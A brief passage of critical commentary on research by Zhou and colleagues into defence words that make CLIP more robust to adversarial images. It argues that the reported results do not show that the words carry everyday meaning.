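But the choice of odd words does matter. Random letters made CLIP less robust than ordinary templates did, and words chosen using attacked images beat a prompt trained on clean ones. The defence words therefore carry information about the task, in that they change the classifier usefully. If this effect comes from their meanings, replacing "wood" with "timber" should preserve most of the benefit. If it comes from quirks of the text encoder, a synonym might work no better than a random word. Zhou and colleagues don't report how synonyms compare with the original words or with random ones, so their results don't support saying that the words or the vectors have "meaning" in the everyday sense.
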